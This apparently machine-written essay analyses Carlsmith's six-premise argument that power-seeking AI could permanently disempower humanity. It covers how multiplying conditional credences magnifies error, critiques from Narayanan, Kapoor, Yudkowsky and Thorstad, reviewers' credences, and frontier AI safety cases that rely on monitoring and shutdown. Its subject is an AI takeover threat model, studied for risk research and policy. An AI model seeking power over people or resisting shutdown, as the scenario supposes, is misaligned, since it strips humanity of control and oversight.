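# Stress Testing Multi-Step Arguments for AI Catastrophe with Methods for Deep Uncertainty

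## The six-premise argument and the meaning of deep uncertainty

A multi-step, or conjunctive, argument reaches its conclusion only if all its premises are true. Some well-known estimates of the risk that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe have this form. The estimator lists the things that would all have to happen, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get the estimate. People cite such estimates when they argue about how strictly governments should regulate AI.

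Nobody can check such a figure against past cases. Planners in water supply and climate policy have a milder version of this problem, because they must decide now for conditions decades away. They have developed methods for testing a plan against many combinations of assumptions instead of a single forecast. Stress testing an argument for AI catastrophe means varying the probabilities of its premises in the same way and seeing how this affects the conclusion and the policies based on it.

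### Carlsmith's argument

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out a leading argument of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware." Power is useful for many objectives, so he worries that systems with flawed objectives will try to take it from people and keep it.

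The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Claim | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
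| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with effects on the scale of $1 trillion in damage or more | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

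The two credences of 40% lower the final probability more than the other four combined, which multiply to about 32%. The premise about alignment difficulty concerns only the circumstances a system would actually meet. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power improperly under any circumstances, but he thought ordinary testing would expose many dangerous systems before anyone deployed them. He doubts the disempowerment premise because a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of the permanent defeat of the whole species, and people might well respond effectively before it went that far.

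Every credence after the first is conditional. The 65% for high-impact failures is not Carlsmith's probability that such failures will happen by 2070. It is his probability that they will happen in a world where APS systems are feasible, the incentives are strong and alignment is difficult. The rule for combining probabilities of this sort is the chain rule, in which the vertical bar means "given":

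P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The rule does not require the premises to be independent. Any dependence between them is included in the conditional credences, so it is very important that the estimator actually imagine the earlier premises coming true before choosing the next number.

In the appendix to his report, Carlsmith gives a shortened argument that omits the incentives premise. He lowers his credence in alignment difficulty from 40% to 35% there because, without strong incentives, fewer dangerous systems would be tempting enough to deploy. He gives strong incentives 80%, so the two figures imply a credence of about 15% in alignment difficulty if incentives are weak (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%). The inputs are too rough for the 15% to be reliable, but it is well below 40%.

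Confusing conditional and unconditional probabilities can make the total badly wrong. On Carlsmith's numbers, the chance that the first four premises all hold is 13.5%. If a reader took this as the probability of high-impact failures and multiplied it by the 20.8% for the first three premises, the result would be below 3%, because doubts about those three premises would be counted twice. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, restates the six premises as unconditional claims. The conclusion still follows if all six are true, but Carlsmith's credences do not apply to premises in that form.

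### How lightly to hold the numbers

Carlsmith gave numbers because he thought a phrase like "significant risk" would communicate his view less well and make it harder for people to disagree with him productively. A critic of the 5% can point to the premise they disagree with him about. He asked readers to hold the figures "very lightly" for three reasons. The premises are too loosely worded for a prediction market. The people he talks to most about AI risk are his friends and colleagues, a group heavily selected for being worried about it. The whole story also seemed to him "a very specific way things could go," and he suspected that visions of the future of that type are generally wrong. He also acknowledged the objection that splitting a claim into many stages can itself lower the final probability, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy.

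Carlsmith tried low-end and high-end values for the premises, and the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had foremost in mind. The product of the premises' probabilities is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises holding. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

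In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new credences for the separate premises, so readers can still multiply only the 2021 set. *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023) puts the chance that he would live to see humanity disempowered at "greater than 10%". In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written when he left for the AI company in November 2025, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future. These estimates measure different things, since the first has a deadline of 2070, the second covers his lifetime, and the third has no date. But the 2070 estimate alone at least doubled in about a year, although none of the six premises had resolved in that time.

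### From credence to deep uncertainty

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. A 40% credence that aligning APS systems will be difficult, for example, is not an observed frequency, because nobody has observed many civilizations building such systems.

Some people will feel that no single number captures what they believe. They have an imprecise credence, which is a degree of belief given as a set or range of probabilities. Philosophers call the set of probability assignments that a person regards as admissible a credal set. Suppose someone regards any figure from 20% to 60% as admissible for alignment difficulty and accepts Carlsmith's other five credences. Her probability of catastrophe then ranges from about 2.6% to 7.7%. Someone with a best guess and error bars can weight the possibilities and act on the average, but a person with an imprecise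 credence has no such weights.

The idea that some uncertainty can't be expressed as a single number goes back at least to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. He used "risk" for cases where people can calculate the probabilities, as a car insurer does from past accidents, and "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analyzing the risks of frontier AI, describes Knight's uncertainty as the case where people can list the possible events but cannot attach probabilities to them. The paper places frontier AI in a worse condition, which John Kay and Mervyn King call "radical uncertainty," where people cannot even conceive of all the events that matter.

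The definition that planners use is broader than Knight's. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research institute RAND, say that deep uncertainty exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the right model of how the driving forces of the future relate to one another;
- the probability distributions for the key variables in that model;
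- how to value the possible outcomes.

Deep uncertainty can come from disagreement as well as ignorance. If ten experts each hold a precise but different credence, a government that has to listen to all ten is still deeply uncertain. The definition also includes problems that better probabilities would not solve. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* gives a shorter definition that covers the model and the likelihood of future events but leaves out values, which is an important omission for AI.

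### Why the AI case fits

The probabilities are hard to estimate from past cases because no AI system has ever disempowered humanity or come close to doing so. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, describes a field with limited empirical precedent, where people dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the model itself by challenging the mechanism behind Carlsmith's middle premises. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, including power. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this thesis, and that none of the leading defenses establishes one strong enough. The thesis could still be true, but this dispute differs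 in kind from one over whether alignment difficulty deserves 40% or 30%. If Thorstad is right, the explanation of why AI systems would seek power at all lacks adequate support, and adjusting one credence would not obviously fix that.

The catastrophe premise is partly a judgment about what makes a future good, so the argument depends on values even before anyone proposes a policy. Carlsmith gives the premise 95%, but he grants that someone optimistic about the world power-seeking AI systems would create could reject it. Any attempt to slow AI down also involves value judgments. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a treaty to stop work toward superintelligence and describes what each kind of mistake could lead to. Nations that wrongly refuse to sign risk extinction, while nations that wrongly halt give up economic, scientific,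 medical and military benefits and may fall behind countries that keep going.

Better forecasts would not settle that trade-off. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith gives a toy example of two rival countries. If one races ahead alone, the chance of extinction is 50%; if neither races, it is 10%. Whether racing is worth the extra 40 percentage points of risk depends on how much the racing country values a world order of its own making, so two advisers could accept both percentages and still give opposite advice.

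The concept of deep uncertainty fits some premises less well than others. Timelines depends on AI progress, where forecasters can build up a track record on nearer milestones, but they have no comparable way to build one for Disempowerment.

### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should not use these numbers. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considers how a forecaster might convince a skeptic. One way is induction from similar past events. This works well for car accidents, less well for geopolitics and, they argue, not at all for extinction by AI, because no suitable reference class exists. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are not evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. Another way is deduction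 from a trusted theory. This partly works for asteroids, because physics links the many small recorded impacts to the rare large ones, but there is no equivalent theory of technological progress and governance.

That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers." They point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which a high estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times a low one among skilled generalist forecasters.

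They think one cannot simply trust the forecasters with the best records. In their supporting calculation, one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. The second forecaster badly overstates rare risks. Yet under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way of grading forecasts, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead. Their scores differ only on rare events, and only slightly, so luck far outweighs the difference.

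That number depends heavily on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and a rough calculation lowers the requirement to about a hundred thousand forecasts, of which only a thousand or so concern rare events. A dedicated test of that size is conceivable. It would not show that forecasts of AI catastrophe are reliable, though, because skill at predicting other rare events may not carry over, and because detecting a floor of one in a million would take far more questions than detecting a floor of 1%.

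Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from legitimacy that a state owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that a liberal democracy should not base this justification on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and oppose limits on AI development. They want governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible.

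The natural reply is that people who decline to estimate a risk are still betting on it, since, as Carlsmith observes, actions often express bets about the future even when nobody has made an explicit forecast. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of losing 1,000. A government that rejects it on grounds of expected cost is acting as though the risk were below 0.2%, even if no official writes that figure down. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a related point. If the forecasts are so unreliable, the reader argued, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would raise the risk. The reader added that a policy that does well when the risk is negligible should also have to do well when it is high.

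This reply seems right, but it is limited. It shows that unreliable estimates are not a reason to keep the status quo, which is also a policy and has consequences if the risk turns out to be high. It does not make the 5% more reliable, and it does not answer the argument from legitimacy. A government that refuses to coerce people on contested grounds is following a principle about what justifies coercion, and its refusal does not imply any particular probability.

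The two camps disagree less about method than about the size of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates. Carlsmith, who is far more worried, wants governments to gain the ability to slow AI development in case stronger evidence shows that they need it, which he calls "building the brakes." Neither position requires knowing whether the true probability is 2% or 20%, although either could turn out badly at some value between or beyond those two. The remaining questions are how much the estimate changes when its inputs change, and which policy choices do not depend on it.

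## How multiplying premises magnifies error and disagreement

Carlsmith's 5% is the product of six probabilities, so raising any one of them by a quarter while the others stay fixed raises the product by a quarter. Raising the probability for alignment difficulty from 40% to 50% moves the result from 5.1% to 6.4%, as does raising disempowerment from 40% to 50% or timelines from 65% to about 81%.

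Percentage points are therefore a poor guide to which premise matters most. Lowering the catastrophe premise from 95% to 85% reduces the result by about a tenth, while lowering alignment difficulty from 40% to 30% reduces it by a quarter. A better guide is the ratio between the highest and lowest credences that someone finds plausible. A range from 60% to 90% can change the answer by a factor of 1.5, while a range from 5% to 35%, which is just as wide in percentage points, can change it by a factor of seven.

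Changing one credence can lower Carlsmith's result by any factor, but can raise it only until that credence reaches 100%. Certainty about alignment difficulty would multiply the result by 2.5, and certainty about the catastrophe premise would multiply it by only 1.05. Giving disempowerment 1% instead of 40% would divide the result by forty. A reader who now treats timelines and incentives as certain, and keeps the other four credences, gets 9.9%. That is close to Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10%, although he did not explain the revision in this way.

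All of this assumes that the other credences stay fixed, but they may not. Each is conditional on the premises before it, so a reader who changes her mind about what an early premise would involve may have to rethink her credences in the later ones.

### Errors in the same direction

Suppose an estimator sets each of the six credences at 90% of its correct value. Each error would be hard to notice on its own, but the final estimate would be only about 53% of what it should be, since 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. If each credence were set at 80% of its correct value, the final estimate would be about 26% of what it should be.

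Errors in different directions partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum, so independent errors add up like the steps of a random walk. If each of the six credences is wrong by a factor of 1.25, up or down at random, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.7. If all six are wrong in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 3.8. So it matters a lot whether the errors have a common cause that pushes them the same way. Someone with too much faith in institutions, for instance, will probably give too low a credence to both high-impact failures and disempowerment.

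Disagreements compound in the same way, so two people can reach very different results without either holding an extreme view on any premise. If one person's credence is 1.5 times the other's on each of the six premises (60% versus 40%, for example), the first person's final probability is about 11 times the second's. An average factor of 1.85 per premise produces the fortyfold gap between Carlsmith's own low-end and high-end results.

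A reluctance to give high probabilities also limits the final probability. If someone never gives any step more than 80%, the product for a ten-step argument can't exceed about 11%, however good the evidence for each step.

| Highest credence the estimator will give | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% | 36% |
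| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% | 82% |

### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that people should not estimate probabilities this way at all. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that anyone can make almost any event look improbable by listing enough stages on the way to it. He names three faults:

- People multiply the probabilities that the stages have from today's standpoint, when they should imagine that every earlier stage has already happened.
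- They ignore other routes to the outcome, so they treat stages as necessary that are not.
- They avoid high probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the total.

His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later statement of the objection, recounts that Silver listed six stages, from the early "free-for-all" through Iowa and New Hampshire to delegate accumulation and a convention "endgame." He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5 to the sixth power is 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

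Silver's 25% for the last two stages is better evidence against his method than Trump's eventual victory, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. It is not decisive, though, because traders in March knew how convincingly Trump had passed the first four stages, whereas Silver in August had to average over all the ways Trump might pass them, including narrowly. A fair conditional forecast could have been well below 74% and still well above 25%. Even using 74% for the last two stages only raises Silver's overall estimate from 1.6% to 4.6%, so getting a much higher number requires revising the earlier stages as well.

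Failing to condition each premise on the earlier ones can make a conclusion look much less likely than it is. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, each of three premises has an 80% chance of being true, and in the other each has a 20% chance. If we don't know which kind of world we are in, each premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the first premise is true, the world is probably of the first kind, so the second premise has a 68% chance. If the second is also true, the third has about a 76% chance. Multiplying 50%, 68% and 76% gives the correct answer, 26%. With six such premises, multiplying the 50% chances gives 1.6%, while the correct answer is 13%.

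Yudkowsky thinks even people who know the rule will not adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than living through one. He thinks ignoring other routes was not critical to Silver's mistake. But Arbital uses Silver's forecast to illustrate that fault, because Trump won so many delegates that there was no convention fight and the sixth stage was unnecessary.

Carlsmith anticipated these criticisms. His credences are conditional, and for at least one premise he describes how he took the earlier premises into account. He says that high-impact failures are a lot more likely if we suppose that incentives are strong and alignment is difficult. He is also willing to give high numbers, such as 95% for the catastrophe premise. But he cannot show that he adjusted his credences far enough, and he lists this among his worries.

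### Replies to the objection

The programmer Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Yudkowsky called this estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman pointed out that his probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote had explained. He could think of only one main path from freezing to revival, and he put the chance of physically reviving the frozen body, rather than scanning and emulating it, below 0.1%. He had also chosen a threshold in advance and would have signed up if his estimate had exceeded it, so he was not looking for an excuse to be skeptical.

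He conceded that it is hard to imagine several surprising things having happened, and he thought this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also conceded that his first model had so many categories of "other" failure that they added up to a 75% chance of failing. He corrected this in a later version.

Kaufman still thinks the method is good. Businesses routinely use it to estimate how many potential customers will get through a series of steps to a purchase, and he says it does much better there than guessing the overall rate. He also noted that Yudkowsky had offered just two examples of failure. The business comparison supports multiplying good numbers, but the quality of the numbers for AI is in doubt, because a company can measure how many people complete each step, while nobody can measure how often high-impact failures lead to disempowerment.

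The chain rule is a theorem, so the objection has to be about the probabilities being multiplied. Adding stages doesn't change the overall estimate of someone whose credences are consistent. If she gives alignment difficulty 40% and then splits it into two equally likely steps, each step must be about 63% likely, because 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.40. If she instead gives each step 50% because that feels modest, her overall estimate falls to 25%, though she has learned nothing about AI. Splitting a premise is therefore a useful test, because it can reveal an inconsistency that would otherwise stay hidden, and she then has to work out which estimate she believes.

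Arguments that add up many routes to disaster are prone to the opposite error. If there are n independent routes, each with probability q, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Ten routes at 5% each give 40%, and twenty give 64%. A person who is reluctant to go below 5% for anything can therefore make disaster look likely by thinking of more routes. Kaufman gives a simpler example of inconsistent estimates, in which someone assigns 50% to war, 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. These estimates contradict each other unless he thinks any war would involve both countries.

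Both errors appear in a recent exchange about AI. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training aligns them, 70% that better methods work if ordinary training does not, 60% that people shut AI down after a near miss, and 20% that it could not defeat humanity anyway. The chances that each of these protections fails multiply to 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that the estimate had all three faults Yudkowsky describes. He imagined dividing the next century into years and giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. Together, these seemingly cautious estimates imply a 63% chance of doom.

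Bentham's Bulldog's defense, which Harms quotes, is that he did condition on the earlier protections failing, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Harms answers that saying he conditioned does not mean he did. Arithmetic cannot settle which of them is right, but replacing the estimates for the three middle protections with even odds raises the result from 2.6% to 9%. Most of Bentham's Bulldog's optimism therefore comes from three moderately hopeful judgments, and a critic would do better to argue about those than about the number of stages.

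### Carlsmith's own checks

Carlsmith tested his estimate with a shorter version of the argument. It keeps the premises about timelines (65%) and alignment difficulty (35%) and merges the rest into one, that the deployed systems disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to the same 5%.

The two versions are slightly inconsistent. Whenever all six premises of the long argument are true, so are all three premises of the short one. The short argument should therefore be at least as probable, but its probability comes out about half a percentage point lower. Raising its final 20% to about 23% would fix this. The gap is trivial given how rough the numbers are, but it shows how hard it is to keep such credences consistent, even for someone who is trying.

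The agreement between the versions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith already had the six-premise answer in mind and tried to make his probabilities consistent. He says the exercise does little to remove bias, though he found the cross-checking somewhat helpful. He thought that expanding the argument into many more premises might also be valuable, to bring out steps hidden in the six, but he did not attempt it.

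He also restated both versions in terms of survival, so that each premise describes a way humanity could avoid the catastrophe. In the long version, the probability of each premise is conditional on the earlier protections having failed.

| What prevents the catastrophe | Chance, if the earlier protections fail | Contribution to survival |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are not feasible by 2070 | 35% | 35.0 points |
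| Incentives to build them are weak | 20% | 13.0 points |
| Alignment is not much harder | 60% | 31.2 points |
| No high-impact failures occur | 35% | 7.3 points |
| Failures stop short of disempowerment | 60% | 8.1 points |
| Disempowerment is not a catastrophe | 5% | 0.3 points |
| Total | | 94.9 points |

These are the original numbers subtracted from 100%, so the total had to be about 95%. Readers can check whether each figure still seems right when it describes a good outcome. Someone might accept a 40% chance that failures grow into disempowerment but doubt the equivalent 60% chance that people contain AI systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage. In the table, over a third of the 95% comes from the chance that the technology does not arrive by 2070, which won't reassure anyone who expects it sooner.

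### The missing term

Because the product is only a lower bound, the full formula needs a second term:

P(catastrophe) = P(all premises true) + P(some premise false) × P(catastrophe | some premise false)

With his numbers, the total probability is 5.1% + 94.9% × r, where r is the probability of catastrophe when at least one premise is false. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, which implies that r is between about 1% and 2%. Because r is multiplied by almost 95%, each percentage point added to r adds almost one point to the total. If r is 5%, the total is 9.9%, and if r is 10%, the total is 14.6%.

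The survival table helps judge which values are reasonable. The first row contributes little to the missing term, because if APS systems are not feasible by 2070, only a less capable system could cause the catastrophe by then, a possibility Carlsmith mentions. The third row could contribute more. It covers worlds in which safe systems are not much harder to build than dangerous ones, but somebody might carelessly deploy a dangerous one. If such worlds have a 5% risk of catastrophe, they alone add 1.6 points, which is most of Carlsmith's allowance. He does say that he would feel much less worried if he learned that a premise was false, which favors a small r.

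The size of the missing term also depends on which catastrophes count. Carlsmith leaves out cases where AI gives the wrong people power and cases where misaligned systems do terminal damage without seeking power. Harms notes that Bentham's Bulldog puts the risk from human misuse of AI, one of the excluded cases, at 8%, about three times the 2.6% product he gets for misalignment. Harms adds other routes to catastrophe, such as people gradually losing influence as AI systems outcompete them, and routes nobody has thought of.

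Calling the product a "lower bound" can also mislead, because it is a lower bound on the risk only if the credences in it are right. A critic who assigns 10% to alignment difficulty can agree that the formula leaves out some routes to catastrophe and still believe the true risk is below 5%.

### The same arithmetic in safety cases

The same problem applies to a safety case, which is a developer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough to deploy. If the case depends on several claims all being true, each additional uncertain claim reduces confidence that the system is safe.

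In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the claim that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. They assigned illustrative probabilities to three supporting claims: monitoring detects the attack within a day (60%), staff update the safety case within five days (90%), and the developer shuts the system down within one more day (80%). They also assigned probabilities between 70% and 90% to each of four side-claims about the quality of the evidence and the soundness of the reasoning. Multiplying all seven probabilities gives about 17%.

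They also tried a more conservative method, which subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%. The doubts added up to 150%, so this method gave no confidence. To reach 95% confidence by either method, each of the seven components would need about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard to achieve, and a complete safety case has far more than seven components.

Developers can at least use the proportional rule to decide which claims to work on. If resolving a doubt about monitoring raises the probability of that claim from 60% to 85%, the overall figure rises from 17% to 25%. Raising the probability of the shutdown claim from 80% to 90% increases the overall figure only to 20%.

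The product method assumes that the claims are independent. Barrett and colleagues doubt this because the same team and budget may support monitoring, revision and shutdown. If the three tend to succeed or fail together, the true figure is higher than 17%. Barrett and colleagues say that adding up doubts also assumes independence, but the lower bound it gives holds however the claims are related.

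A more thorough case can also score worse only because it states more of its assumptions. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who designed the method, suggest adjusting the result upward by hand when an argument takes many small, well-supported steps. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments hard to compare. They see more promise in supporting a claim with several different lines of evidence, so that the claim can still hold if one of them fails.

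Safety cases also leave out a term, the chance of disaster if the claim is false. Having 17% confidence in the seven-day claim does not mean an 83% chance of disaster, because the attack may never come or another safeguard may stop it.

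## What reviewers, forecasters and surveys say about each premise

Carlsmith published his reviewers' credences alongside his own, so readers can see how far informed people differ on each premise. The reviewers included philosophers and AI safety researchers, and two stayed anonymous. Their overall probabilities of catastrophe by 2070 range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Ten people, including Carlsmith, gave a credence for each of the six premises and an overall probability, which did not have to equal the product of the six credences.

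| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.6% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
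| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anon 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Three more reviewers did not give a separate probability for every premise. Soares, whose overall figure was above 77%, merged several premises. He put 85% on timelines, 95% on something like alignment difficulty, and 95% on existential catastrophe if people deploy the resulting systems. Wallace did not give a probability for the catastrophe premise. His overall figure was 2%, mostly because he put only 10% on timelines. The second anonymous reviewer put at least 99% on timelines but far below 1% on disempowerment,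 gave no probability for alignment difficulty, and may have misread the last premise. Their overall figure was below 0.001%.

Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 44%, but he puts the probability of catastrophe at 65%. He may expect catastrophe by routes that the premises leave out. For this to explain the whole gap, he would have to think catastrophe 38% likely when at least one premise is false. Carlsmith's allowance for such cases implies 1% or 2%. If Kokotajlo also thinks there is almost no risk without APS systems, the figure rises to 64% for cases where a premise is false but APS systems exist.

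The other explanation is that he does not trust the product. He told Carlsmith that he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and gave some weight to the views of people more pessimistic than himself. For the product to reach 65% with timelines left at 77%, his other five credences would have to average about 97%. Either way, his six credences do not fully capture his view, and anyone who used only their product would understate his estimate by a third. In the other complete rows, the overall figure matches the product to within rounding. Those reviewers probably just multiplied, in which case their overall figures are not an independent check on their premises.

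### Which premises divide the reviewers

Carlsmith did not do the calculations in this part. They use nine of the complete rows and leave out Thorstad's, which is so extreme that it would dominate every result. One simple test keeps five of Carlsmith's credences and replaces the sixth with the lowest and then the highest that any of the nine people gave for that premise.

| Premise | Range among the nine | Carlsmith's 5.1% becomes | Share of the disagreement |
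|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 25–90% | 2.0–7.1% | 20% |
| Incentives | 50–90% | 3.2–5.8% | 2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 15–80% | 1.9–10.3% | 25% |
| High-impact failures | 10–90% | 0.8–7.1% | 17% |
| Disempowerment | 20–95% | 2.6–12.2% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 50–98% | 2.7–5.3% | 11% |

Replacing Carlsmith's probability for any single premise with someone else's does not bring his overall estimate anywhere near 44%, or down to 0.4%. People reach those figures by differing from him in the same direction on several premises. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's probabilities are equal to or higher than Carlsmith's on every premise, while Aschenbrenner's and Garfinkel's are all equal or lower.

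This effect can be measured using the logarithm of the product, which has a variance of 2.34 across the nine people. If people's credences in different premises were unrelated, the variances of the logarithms of the six credences would add up to about that number, but they add up to only 1.17. The other half of the variance arises because people who give one premise a high credence tend to give high credences to others. A typical reviewer's product differs from the group's geometric mean of 4.7% by a factor of 4.6. Without the correlation, the factor would be about 2.9.

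The last column of the table divides the total among the premises. A premise's share is the covariance between its logarithm and the logarithm of the product, divided by 2.34. Disempowerment and alignment difficulty have the largest shares. Incentives has a very small share because people who doubt that premise don't consistently have low products.

The correlation has at least two possible explanations. A common cause, such as confidence that people will fix problems in time, may lower several credences together. Or a reviewer might start with an overall sense of how dangerous AI is and choose six numbers that fit it. In that case, we could learn less from the premises about why reviewers disagree than it appears. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the table.

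Nine people is a very small sample, so removing one can change the results a lot. The premise about high-impact failures has the largest variance of any premise on its own (0.41), but removing Anon 1, who gave it 10%, cuts that to 0.07. Anon 1 expected warning signs and feedback to prevent large failures, but thought that any that still happened would very probably end in disempowerment. These two credences multiply to 9%, not far below Aschenbrenner's 13%. Removing Garfinkel instead lowers the share for alignment difficulty from 25% to 13% and raises the share for high-impact failures from 17% to 24%.

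Adding Thorstad raises the variance from 2.34 to about 15.7. Alignment difficulty then accounts for 47% of the variance and disempowerment for 36%, while the share from timelines falls below 1%. The ratio of the highest product to the lowest rises from 107 to about two million. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment therefore seem to divide these reviewers more than incentives does, though the exact percentages should not be taken seriously.

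### Do the systems of 2026 settle the first two premises?

The premise requires that people can affordably build APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, can plan and are strategically aware. The reviewers wrote years before today's AI systems existed, and several of their low overall estimates rest on doubts about when APS systems could be built.

The best systems of late 2026 meet much of this description. They work as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved theorems that human mathematicians had long failed to prove. Progress has also been faster than expected. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, in hours of expert work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the best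 result as 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026. The median expert surveyed that spring expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours by May 8.

Strategic awareness is harder to check. A language model can easily explain why power is useful, but it may not use that understanding when it plans.

The same survey, part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), used a stricter standard. LEAP regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree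 such a system exists before 2100, and, if so, a 75% chance that it would happen by 2065. Multiplying these gives roughly 60% by 2065, which is close to Carlsmith's 65% for timelines but applies to a much more demanding kind of system.

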